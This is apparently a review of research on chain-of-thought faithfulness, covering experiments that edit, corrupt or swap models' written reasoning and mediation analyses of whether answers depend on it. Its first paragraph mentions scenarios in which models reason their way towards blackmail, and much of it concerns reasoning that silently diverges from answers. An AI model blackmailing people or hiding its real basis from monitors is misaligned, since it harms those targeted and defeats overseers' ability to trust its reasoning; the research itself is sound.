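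Edits can also fail because they read unlike the model's own text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which models reason their way towards blackmail. They inserted sentences expressing, for instance, doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten or taken from other reasoning, and others were sampled from the same model at the point of insertion. The handwritten and borrowed sentences mostly changed the blackmail rate very little, whereas some kinds of sampled sentence eliminated blackmail. Handwritten sentences left the next stretch of reasoning unaffected in 24.5 per cent of cases, compared with 11.4 per cent for sampled ones. Wording is less of a problem with a flipped rubric entry, which looks like any other entry, but its content may still be something the model was unlikely to write.

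Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, asked four open reasoning models whether someone had modified their reasoning. They had altered half of the samples, some drastically, such as by deleting the second half of the reasoning. The models did no better than chance without a warning that this might have happened, and only modestly better with one, often not significantly so. Deliberate resistance to tampering is therefore an unlikely explanation for most refusals. Error correction remains possible, because a model can answer from the code without being able to report that the trace was altered, and Napa and colleagues did not test false values of the kind that Somov and colleagues planted.

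Some failures to respond to an edit can't be error correction. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test in which a model judged replies to health questions against a criterion supplied in the prompt. The researchers reversed the criterion and left the conversation and the reply unchanged. The verdict should have reversed too, but it did so in only 16.8 per cent of pairs with Gemma and 32.2 per cent with Llama. The new criterion did not contradict any fact in the input, so the judge had no error to correct. However, another language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been exact opposites. The criterion was also an instruction, not a label the judge had written, so the result shows that the models were insensitive to rubrics in general more than that they bypassed their own.

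### Edited drafts in reasoning models

Somov and colleagues switched off Qwen 3's built-in reasoning, and their models had to answer immediately after the edited label. Many current models write a long draft before answering, where they can notice an error and object to it. This makes an edit harder to score, because a model that openly rejects a false step has in a sense used it, even if its answer stays the same.

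In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) handled this by accepting either response. They inserted a false step into the drafts of six open models, such as one relabelling option A as B and B as C. A model passed if it adopted the new labels and changed its conclusion to match, or if it explicitly corrected the step and kept its conclusion. Average pass rates were 46 to 58 per cent on graduate-level science questions and 49 to 68 per cent on simpler factual ones. Pass rates also depended heavily on how the step was phrased. On the science questions, QwQ-32B passed the relabelling test 40 per cent of the time when the step was phrased as ordinary reasoning and 69 per cent when it was phrased as a reconsideration.

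They also rewrote the end of the draft to favour a different option, then checked whether the final answer matched it. QwQ-32B's answer matched only 13 per cent of the time on the factual questions. The explanation that models write between the draft and the answer seems to affect whether the two match. In one case, the altered draft ended with B, and the model answered B when it had to reply at once but A when it could explain itself first. In most settings, immediate answers matched the draft more often, so some models evidently worked out the answer again while explaining it.

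A mismatch of this kind is weaker evidence of bypass than a wrong total on a rubric. Some edits only added a final sentence with a different answer and left the reasoning for the original answer in place. A model that keeps the original answer may be relying on that reasoning and discounting the added sentence. Xiong and colleagues accept that this can improve accuracy, but they count it as a failure because people who monitor a draft need the answer to follow its conclusion.

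Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, ran a larger test, with 7,186 problems and twelve open reasoning models. They started each model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a wrong answer and let the model continue. To pass, a model had to be coherent with and without the planted argument, and the argument had to change either the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer. A model that departed from the argument counted as coherent only if it identified the flaw. Dropping the error without comment, which Han and colleagues call silent correction, counted as incoherent.

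Models failed in 49.7 per cent of cases. Pass rates by model ranged from 26 per cent for Magistral-Small to 73 per cent for Qwen3-32B. By subject, they ranged from 24 per cent on code to 70 per cent on legal questions, with mathematics at 28 per cent. But the formula is stricter than the one Xiong and colleagues used. A model that openly finds the planted error and returns to its original answer fails, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Neither had changed in more than half of the failures on code and mathematics, so some of these may be open corrections that Xiong and colleagues would have passed.

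Both teams found lower scores after reinforcement learning. In RFEval, adding it to models that had already learned from worked examples lowered the pass rate from 60 to 46 per cent for MiMo-7B and from 61 to 51 per cent for Olmo-3-7B. Xiong and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with OR1, a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The share of answers that matched the altered draft fell from 41 to 30 per cent on science questions and from 82 to 50 per cent on factual ones. Han and colleagues point out that this training typically rewards correct answers, not consistency between reasoning and answer. Since the planted arguments were always wrong, part of the decline in RFEval could also come from the models getting better at recovering from errors.

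All of these experiments used open models, because researchers have to write part of the model's reply, and most companies don't allow this for their strongest systems. Han and colleagues tried to work around this on mathematics problems by presenting the flawed argument as an earlier turn in a conversation and asking the model to continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 87 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1 only 13 per cent. GPT-5.1 often treated the argument as the user's and criticised it, so its low score is weak evidence of whether it relies on its own reasoning.

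## Deleting and corrupting written reasoning

Changing a rubric entry implies one new score, but changing a sentence in a chain of thought often doesn't imply any particular new answer. Researchers who study free-text reasoning therefore usually test whether the answer changes at all when they delete or corrupt part of the reasoning.

### Four tests from 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced four tests that later work builds on. They used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one algebra question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model reasoned that 24 per cent of 30 per cent is 7.2 per cent, and chose that option.

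| Test | Change to the reasoning | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut it off after a given sentence and ask for the answer | If the answer stays the same, the later sentences probably didn't matter |
| Added mistake | Put an error in one sentence and let the model write the rest | If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored that sentence |
| Filler tokens | Replace all of it with dots | If accuracy rises above the level without reasoning, extra computation helps whatever the text says |
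| Paraphrase | Reword the beginning and let the model write the rest | If accuracy falls, the exact wording may have carried hidden information |

The filler test is needed because a transformer performs more computation when there are more tokens between the question and the answer. In the television example, changing 24 per cent to 20 per cent led the model to reach 6 per cent, which wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67 per cent.

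For the first two tests, Lanham and colleagues averaged the share of changed answers over all the points where they cut or altered the reasoning. The table shows five of the eight sets.

| Questions | Early answering | Added mistake | Accuracy gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 points |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 points |
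| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 points |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 points |

The model answered 96 per cent of the ARC Easy questions correctly without reasoning, so there was little for the reasoning to change. But on LogiQA, reasoning often changed the answer while barely improving accuracy, so how much the answers depended on reasoning did not simply follow from how much it helped.

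Dots did not raise accuracy on any of the tasks, and paraphrasing the reasoning made almost no difference. So neither extra computation nor a code hidden in the wording seemed to explain why reasoning helped this model.

To study the effect of model size, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of answers that differ with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, this share was higher for a model with 13 billion parameters than for one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the share fell as models grew and as the sums became easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a larger model can more often answer confidently before it writes anything.

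This measure can be misleading for weak models. A model that picks option A for almost every question will give the same answer with and without reasoning, so its answers will appear not to depend on its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found that correcting for such biases removes much of the apparent unfaithfulness of small models, and that the measure is strongly correlated with accuracy.

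The size trend can also reverse. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) used tasks on which every capable model performs at chance unless it writes out the steps. When the researchers replaced one step with a wrong but valid one and let the model continue, larger models followed the altered step more often than smaller ones. This is compatible with the 2023 result, because a larger model depends less on its steps only if it can answer without them.

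### Dots in place of reasoning

Some newer models benefit from filler. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 counting tokens between the question and the answer raised the accuracy of Kimi, a large open model, from 27.3 to 35.6 per cent on a two-fact addition task. Filler before the question did not help, which fits the idea that the model uses the extra positions to work on the question.

The benefit of filler varies widely. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B on three synthetic tasks. Every kind of filler helped it count variables, but none helped with arithmetic. On multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but lists of animals or colours reduced it to nearly zero. Filler never matched ordinary written reasoning. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on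 MMLU and ARC, mostly in smaller models.

These results mean that some of the accuracy a chain of thought adds may come from the extra computation, so a higher score with reasoning does not by itself show that the answer depends on what the reasoning states.

Filler can also be used to test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole chain with a single "..." and check whether the answer changes. They use only one because they found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. If the answer changes, something about the chain mattered, but the test doesn't show which step.

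### Continuing from a wrong step

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) extended the added-mistake test and classified what models do after the error. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They then altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue.

In their example, a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more, and the model writes that she has 8. In the altered step, she buys 7 and has 12. If the model continues "She now has 12 apples", the error has carried through. If it writes "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7", it has corrected itself. If it writes "So she has 8 apples total", it has silently bypassed the error.

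The next table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, an open model, over 21,238 continuations. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| Questions | Original accuracy | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error carried into answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

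The harder a benchmark was for Gemma, the more often the model followed the error. The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two people checked 35 of its cases that the scoring program had counted as carried errors, and found that the model had reached the right answer in 14. The program had usually picked up a stray letter "A" as the answer. In a small random sample scored by hand, the rate was 24 per cent for BIG-Bench Hard, 15 per cent for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks stayed the same.

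### Harder questions or different errors

The three sets differ in both difficulty and the type of error introduced. On GSM8K, Jia and Mu had changed numbers and operators, while on the other two they had inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. To separate the two effects, they added false statements to GSM8K and wrong numbers to the multi-step arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how often the error carried into the answer.

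| Type of error | GSM8K | Multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of error carried through to the answer more often on the harder problems. The size of a numerical error made little difference. On multi-step arithmetic, adding 1 to a number carried through 68.1 per cent of the time, and doubling it did so 66.4 per cent of the time.

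In a regression over all the data, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8 per cent of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8 per cent to the type of error. This understates the role of error type. On multi-step arithmetic, wrong numbers carried through more than three times as often as false statements did. The hardest level contained only wrong numbers, so the regression couldn't separate the two factors there.

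Better evidence for the effect of difficulty comes from within MMLU, where the question format and the types of error are the same for every subject. The rate at which Gemma followed errors ranged from 7.5 per cent on high-school psychology, where it was 93 per cent accurate, to 53.7 per cent on global facts. On college mathematics, it followed errors in 52.2 per cent of cases and was only 36 per cent accurate. Difficulty depends on the model, and Llama-3.1-8B, which was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets, also followed more errors on each, with rates of 12.4, 62.8 and 65.5 per cent.

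### A model trained to reason

Jia and Mu also tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, or trained on the larger model's reasoning. It followed errors in only 5.1 per cent of cases on GSM8K, 2.7 per cent on MMLU and 16.8 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu suggest that reasoning training teaches a model to check its work.

The low rate on MMLU fits the difficulty pattern, although they describe it as an exception. This model was more accurate on MMLU (52.4 per cent) than on GSM8K (38.5 per cent), so MMLU was the easier set for it.

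The comparison with Gemma is less reliable. The distilled model writes a block of private thinking and then a numbered solution, and Jia and Mu altered only the solution. If the thinking stayed in its context, the model could have taken the correct values from it. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was also far below the published figure of about 85 per cent, probably because they always chose the most probable token, whereas the published tests sample with some randomness.

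### Silent bypass or self-correction

Jia and Mu used another language model, Claude Haiku, to decide whether a model that recovered from an error had bypassed it or corrected it. When they repeated this with four different prompts for Claude Haiku, the share of the 15,336 recoveries classified as bypasses ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent.

Ambiguous cases explain the wide range. In one, the step was altered to give "not(True)" as True, but the model went on to use the correct value, False, without mentioning the error. It may have noticed the false claim and rejected it, or worked out the value again without using the claim. Such cases counted as implicit corrections under the main prompt, but the people who labelled a sample counted them as bypass. The two annotators agreed on 97.4 per cent of cases, so a clear definition makes the labels reliable. But the definition covers only what the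 model writes, which cannot show whether it noticed the error.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, inserted wrong numbers into solutions by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They labelled the recoveries by hand because they could not build an accurate automatic labeller. All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. In GPT-4, the larger error led to more announced corrections and fewer silent recoveries, while in the other two it mainly led to more silent ones. The same change therefore affected announced and silent recovery differently, which suggests that they are separate processes, even though a judge often cannot tell them apart.

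The share of errors that carry into the answer does not have this problem, because measuring it only requires checking the final answer. The difficulty pattern is based on that share.

### The answer line

Many benchmark solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24," so corrupting the end of a solution usually corrupts this line too. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) argues that many corruption tests therefore detect where a solution states its answer rather than which steps produced it.

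Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, complete GSM8K solutions with wrong steps in the first, middle or last third. Corrupting the last third lowered accuracy from 0.97 to 0.21, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. When Garcia removed the answer line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 0.04.

A second experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer.

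| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Wrong reasoning made little difference when the answer line was correct. But when the answer line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger. The answer line had more influence, but both models also used the reasoning.

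The answer line influenced the largest model much less. Given correct reasoning and a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line every time, Mistral-7B in 98 per cent of cases and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1 per cent. These figures exaggerate the effect of size, because the two smaller models were given a more forceful version of the wrong line. With the ordinary version, the rate for Qwen 2.5 was 59 per cent at 7 billion parameters, 6 per cent at 14 billion and 1 per cent at 32 billion. The 32-billion model answered correctly 94 per cent of the time despite the wrong line, but only 30 per cent of the time from the question alone, so it must have relied on the written steps.

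The position of the wrong answer also mattered. When Garcia moved it from the end of the solution to a heading before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in only 2 per cent of cases.

The objection concerns how models read finished solutions. When Garcia interrupted Qwen 2.5-3B while it was writing its own solutions and asked for an answer, the model was right 2 per cent of the time after the first step and 56 per cent after the last. The model evidently needed the steps to reach its answer, but a different final line could later override them. When Garcia put wrong answer lines on solutions the model had written, the model followed those lines 69 per cent of the time.

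Removing a line can have side effects. In one version, Garcia replaced the answer line with a sentence about verifying the computation, and Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral replacement still cut its accuracy from 61 to 27 per cent before any corruption. Among the 76 questions it could solve with or without the answer line, removing the line reduced the effect of corrupting the last third of the reasoning from 97 points to 11.

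### Three controls

Garcia proposes three requirements for any study that corrupts reasoning:

1. Ask the question without the reasoning, and check that accuracy is clearly lower. Otherwise the model may be answering from the question, and its resistance to corruption reveals little about the reasoning.
2. Record where the reasoning states the final answer.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

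Garcia also recommends repeating the test without the answer line when solutions end with one. Earlier studies that corrupted finished solutions and found that the last steps mattered most may have measured the effect of the answer line, at least in models of up to about 14 billion parameters.

Garcia presents one experiment as a repeat of Lanham and colleagues' protocol on GSM8K, but Lanham and colleagues did not use GSM8K. In their added-mistake test, the model also wrote a new ending after the error, which replaced the old answer line. When they reworded chains, they changed only the beginning, because the end almost always states the answer. Their early-answering test is more vulnerable to this problem because every cut removes the final line, so some of the changed answers may reflect the loss of a stated answer rather than the loss of reasoning. Edits to rubrics mostly avoid the problem,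 because a list of true and false entries does not contain the score.

Jia and Mu also made the model write a new ending, but some of the statements they inserted gave an answer. On MMLU, confidently asserting a wrong answer misled Gemma in 31.0 per cent of cases, compared with 8.5 per cent for contradicting a fact. On GSM8K, Llama usually treated the asserted answer as final and stopped writing. The difficulty pattern does not depend on these cases, because contradicting a fact, which gives no answer, misled Gemma in 32.4 per cent of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, although the scoring errors there probably inflate that figure.

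The first control also affects how to read Gemma's 94.5 per cent bypass rate on GSM8K. Mistral-7B and Qwen 2.5-7B solved only about 5 per cent of Garcia's GSM8K problems from the question alone. If Gemma is similar, it needed to write steps to solve such problems, but it did not need the particular step that Jia and Mu had altered, because it could work out the value again from the question.

### Influence along the chain

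Other work measures how influence changes from the first step to the last. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt one step, delete all later steps and have the model answer immediately. They measure the model's margin, which is its score for the correct next token minus its score for the best wrong one, scaled so that different models are comparable. The effect of the change is

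effect = 100 × (margin with full chain − margin with corrupted chain) / |margin with full chain|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 75. If the corrupted chain makes the model more confident in the correct answer, the effect is negative.

They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic, logic and bracket-matching problems. They call the step with the largest effect the reasoning horizon, and report that it falls 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the chain, after which steps contribute little or do harm. In their own table, however, the horizons range from 63 to 100 per cent, and only three of the nine pairings of model and task fall within the stated range. For two models on the logic task, the horizon was the last step, so there was no later decline.

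A decline may also come from the experiment's design, because corrupting a late step leaves all the earlier ones intact, and those may already be enough for the model to reach the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which weakens their suggestion that developers could cut off all reasoning after the horizon.

Ye and colleagues' most unusual result came from Gemma on the logic task. Gemma was 99 per cent accurate, but the average effect was −52.5, meaning that corrupting the chain made it more confident in the right answer. A negative effect shows that the answer does depend on the chain, but in the wrong direction, although Ye and colleagues interpret it as reasoning that plays no causal part. The way the chain was corrupted may have contributed to the effect. In one example, "Every wumpus is a zumpus" becomes "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the word "No" could favour the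 answer "False" on questions where that is correct.

Three of these studies disagree about where influence is greatest, and much of the disagreement probably comes from what follows the altered step.

| Study | What follows the altered step | Where changes had most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia | The rest of the original solution | The answer line, if there was one |
| Ye and colleagues | Nothing, as the model answers at once | The last 40 per cent of the chain |
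| Jia and Mu | New steps written by the model | Near the beginning |

In Jia and Mu's experiments, errors a quarter of the way through the reasoning carried into the answer in 33.5 per cent of cases, and errors three-quarters of the way through did so in 22.5 per cent. An early error has more steps to spread through. In Garcia's tests on synthetic problems with no answer line, the first third mattered most, because it set out the quantities that the later steps used. Corrupting it lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80 to 3 per cent.

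Early answering avoids introducing false steps. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) applies it to reasoning models, leaving out questions that the model can answer correctly without reasoning, which amounts to Garcia's first control. It forces an answer after each sentence to look for the point at which the model becomes committed to its eventual answer. Sentences after that point are the best candidates for text that accompanies the answer without affecting it.

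### How far the answer depends on the reasoning

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) finds the same difficulty pattern using a different measure. It looks for consequential steps, which lastingly shift the outcome the model is heading towards. Responses to problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, almost always contained at least one. Such steps were less common in responses to GSM8K and MATH500, where the model could often do without any particular sentence.

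The evidence therefore suggests that how much a model's output depends on its written reasoning varies with the task, the format and the model. Within MMLU alone, Gemma followed errors about seven times as often in one subject as in another, and moving a wrong answer from the end of a solution to the top almost eliminated its influence on Qwen 2.5-7B. A developer relying on a model's written reasoning in medical cases would have to test that model on medical cases of similar difficulty, with the reasoning in the same format as in actual use.

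## Mediation analysis of how much of the effect passes through the label

Corrupting a chain of thought can show that the answer depends on it, but not how much of the input's influence on the answer passes through it. Mediation analysis splits this influence into a part that goes through the label and a part that goes around it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gave the definitions that researchers now apply to language models.

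Let Y(x, m) be the answer when the input is x and the label is m, and let M(x) be the label that the model writes for x when nobody interferes. If the input changes from 0 to 1, the effects are

total effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

where E is the average. For the total effect, the input changes and the label changes with it. For the direct effect, the input changes but the label stays as the model wrote it for the old input. For the indirect effect, the input stays the same, but the model receives the label it would have written for the new input.

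### Why the parts need not add up

In the ice example, let x = 1 if the script contains the sentence about spacing, m = 1 if entry B is true, and Y = 1 if the grader awards the two points for spacing. Suppose the grader always fills in entry B correctly, so m = x unless someone edits the entry. The probabilities here are invented.

| Sentence about spacing | Entry B | Probability of the two points |
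|---|---|---|
| Present (x = 1) | True (m = 1) | 0.9 |
| Present (x = 1) | False (m = 0) | 0.6 |
| Absent (x = 0) | True (m = 1) | 0.5 |
| Absent (x = 0) | False (m = 0) | 0.1 |

The total effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the direct effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the indirect effect is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The direct and indirect effects sum to 0.9, more than the total, because the sentence and the entry partly substitute for each other. Marking entry B true raises the probability by 0.4 when the sentence is absent but only by 0.3 when it is present.

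Someone could therefore report that half the effect is mediated, since 0.4 / 0.8 = 50 per cent. But someone who started from a script that contains the sentence and changed only the entry would see the probability fall from 0.9 to 0.6 and report that 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5 per cent is mediated. Both calculations are correct. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the direct effect of a change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, which here is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) instead defines the indirect effect as E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))], so that the direct and indirect effects always sum to the total. Readers therefore need to know the starting point and the definition to interpret a claim that half the effect is mediated.

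The discrepancy can be much larger. The direct and indirect effects each equal the total effect if the grader awards the points for either the sentence or a true entry, and each is zero if it requires both. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The drug cures this patient but has no natural direct effect on them.

### When the label varies

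Real graders make mistakes. Suppose this one marks entry B true for 90 per cent of scripts with the sentence and 20 per cent of scripts without it. The indirect effect is then the change in the label multiplied by the answer's response to the label:

(0.9 − 0.2) × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.28

The indirect effect can be small because the input rarely changes the label or because the label rarely changes the answer. A grader that marked entry B true for every script would have an indirect effect of zero, even if the score changed every time a teacher corrected the entry. A low indirect effect therefore does not show that a model ignores its labels.

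In medicine, natural effects are hard to measure because researchers would need to know how much aspirin each patient takes both with and without the drug, and they can rarely test the same patient twice under the same conditions. With a language model, a researcher can run both inputs and paste the label from one into the context of the other.

This also removes the need for the front-door criterion, which Somov and colleagues invoked. The criterion allows researchers to estimate the effect of X on Y from observation alone, even if a hidden cause affects both. Its formula is

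P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

The front-door formula requires that every causal path from X to Y pass through M, that no hidden cause affect both X and M, and that X account for any other association between M and Y. The first condition assumes that none of X's effect on Y bypasses M, which is the point in dispute. If half the scripts contain the sentence, the formula gives a total effect for the error-prone grader of 0.7 × (0.70 − 0.35) = 0.245, because it omits the direct path from X to Y. The true total effect is 0.87 − 0.18 = 0.69.

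### Swapping the reasoning between two problems

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) applied these definitions to twelve language models. They had GPT-4 alter each problem slightly and removed poor alterations by hand. For example, they changed a question about whether Poseidon is similar to Vulcan to ask about Neptune instead, which changes the answer from no to yes. They then paired each version of a problem with the reasoning for the other version. The direct effect is the drop in accuracy when the problem changes but the reasoning stays the same, and the indirect effect is the drop when the reasoning changes but the problem stays the same. In both cases, accuracy is measured against the correct answer to the original problem.

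The next table gives the effects, in percentage points, for two models that wrote their own reasoning.

| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

GPT-4 had a lower indirect effect than ChatGPT on word problems, although it solved more of them. Paul and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often treated the swapped steps as mistakes and wrote correct ones, so some of the difference reflects error correction.

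For all twelve models, they also ran a version in which GPT-4 wrote the reasoning. The table shows five of them.

| Model | StrategyQA, indirect | StrategyQA, direct | GSM8K, indirect | GSM8K, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 24.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 8.4 | 30.5 | 1.4 | 36.7 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 26.6 | 30.6 | 57.2 | 5.2 |
| ChatGPT | 2.6 | 13.6 | 57.8 | 16.6 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 36.9 | 35.7 | 31.2 | 12.2 |

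Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models rely less on their reasoning. The results for the two LLaMA-2 models support this, but ChatGPT and Stable Vicuna, both trained on human feedback, had large indirect effects on word problems. Stable Vicuna's indirect effect was 45.1 points, compared with a direct effect of 2.4. The indirect effect also varied with the source of the reasoning. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's was 15.3 points with its own reasoning and 2.6 with GPT-4's.

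They call the effects in this second version "controlled". Pearl uses that word for a direct effect measured while the mediator is held at a chosen value. He argues that indirect effects have no controlled version, because holding variables constant cannot switch off the direct route.

Drops in accuracy are also an imperfect measure of influence, since a model near chance has little accuracy to lose. This probably explains why most models showed small effects on the causal task, and it may explain why LLaMA-3-70B's indirect effect fell from 67 points on two-step word problems to 38 on six-step ones. Paul and colleagues take that fall as a sign that longer reasoning is less faithful, but longer problems are usually harder too.

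### Training on counterfactual reasoning

Paul and colleagues then built FRODO, which uses one small model to write the reasoning and another to answer from the problem and the reasoning. The first learns to prefer correct reasoning to irrelevant reasoning or reasoning that leads to a different answer. The second learns to give the correct answer after correct reasoning and the corresponding wrong answer after wrong reasoning. A further term in its loss is

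max(0, 1 − [h(correct answer, correct reasoning) − h(correct answer, wrong reasoning)])

where h is the model's score for the correct answer to the same problem. It penalises the model unless correct reasoning raises that score by at least 1. The formula in the paper has a plus sign in place of the first minus, which would reward the opposite and is presumably a misprint.

On StrategyQA, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with FRODO reached 82.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.1 per cent after ordinary training on written reasoning. The indirect effect rose from 32.2 to 39.9 points. On QuaRel, a set of questions about physical quantities, accuracy rose by 9.3 points but the indirect effect rose by only 2. The indirect effect may have risen partly because a more accurate model has more accuracy to lose.

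In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out that FRODO's answering model still receives the problem, so it could bypass the reasoning. They applied FRODO to newer models and measured how often the answer changed when they replaced the question but kept the reasoning. On a set of science questions, FRODO lowered this rate from 32 to 9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 38 to 47 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

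### Which structure fits which task

Bao and colleagues tested for the presence of each arrow instead of measuring its share of the effect. The table gives their full classification.

| Task | Llama2-7B | Llama2-70B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Common cause | Full connection | Common cause | Common cause |
| Multiplication | Isolation | Full connection | Full connection | Chain |
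| GSM8K | Full connection | Full connection | Chain | Chain |
| ProofWriter (deduction) | Full connection | Full connection | Full connection | Full connection |
| FOLIO (deduction) | Common cause | Isolation | Chain | Isolation |
| LogiQA (exam logic) | Common cause | Isolation | Full connection | Isolation |

The structure affects whether better reasoning helps. When Bao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo correct worked solutions, its accuracy rose from 74 to 100 per cent on GSM8K but stayed at about 77 per cent on addition.

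In this table, Bao and colleagues classify GPT-4 on GSM8K as a chain, but Paul and colleagues found a direct effect of 30 points for the same model and task. The results probably differ because Paul and colleagues changed the problem itself, while Bao and colleagues changed only the instruction.

Both teams found signs that post-training can make a model's answers depend less on its reasoning. In Bao and colleagues' tests of Mistral-7B, the average effect of reasoning on accuracy fell from 20.4 points in the base model to 17.9 after training on example replies and 13.8 after preference training. But Somov and colleagues used the same kind of preference training to make a model follow edited rubrics more often, so the outcome seems to depend on which replies the training favours. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average effect of GPT-3.5-Turbo's reasoning from 20.8 to 25.1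 points and halved the effect of the instruction.

### Measuring and blocking the flow around the reasoning

Swapping reasoning requires a suitable second version of every problem. Jia and colleagues wanted measures that work on any task, so they intervened on attention instead. They stop the answer's positions from attending to either the prompt or the reasoning, and measure how far the probabilities of the answers move:

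direct effect = KL(p(Y | X, M) ‖ p(Y | M))

necessity = KL(p(Y | X, M) ‖ p(Y | X))

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. A second pair of measures uses gradients, which estimate how strongly a tiny change to each token would affect the answer. In this pair, the direct effect is the prompt's share of the total, and necessity is the reasoning's share. An additional test, of sufficiency, checks how confidently another model can predict the answer from the reasoning alone.

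Jia and colleagues validated the measures on two models, using cases where the model's answer had changed after it received a hint. Other AI models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 per cent of cases and that a distilled DeepSeek model did so in 54.3 per cent. Qwen scored as more faithful on the gradient and sufficiency measures but less faithful on the KL measure of necessity. The KL measure of the direct effect also became unstable when a model was nearly certain of its answer. Jia and colleagues therefore prefer gradients, although agreement on the order of two models is weak evidence. Gradients also capture only small changes, and a longer chain of reasoning might account for a larger share of the effect simply because it contains more tokens.

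They then used the same idea in reinforcement learning, with four methods that change only how the model learns from its attempts and rewards.

| Method | Change during each update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer's positions cannot attend to the prompt |
| Gradient mask | The computation is normal, but attention from answer to prompt receives no learning signal |
| CoT gradient | Only the reasoning's positions contribute directly to changes in the model |
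| FACT | A small, deliberately harmful disturbance to the prompt's hidden states teaches the model to rely on them less |

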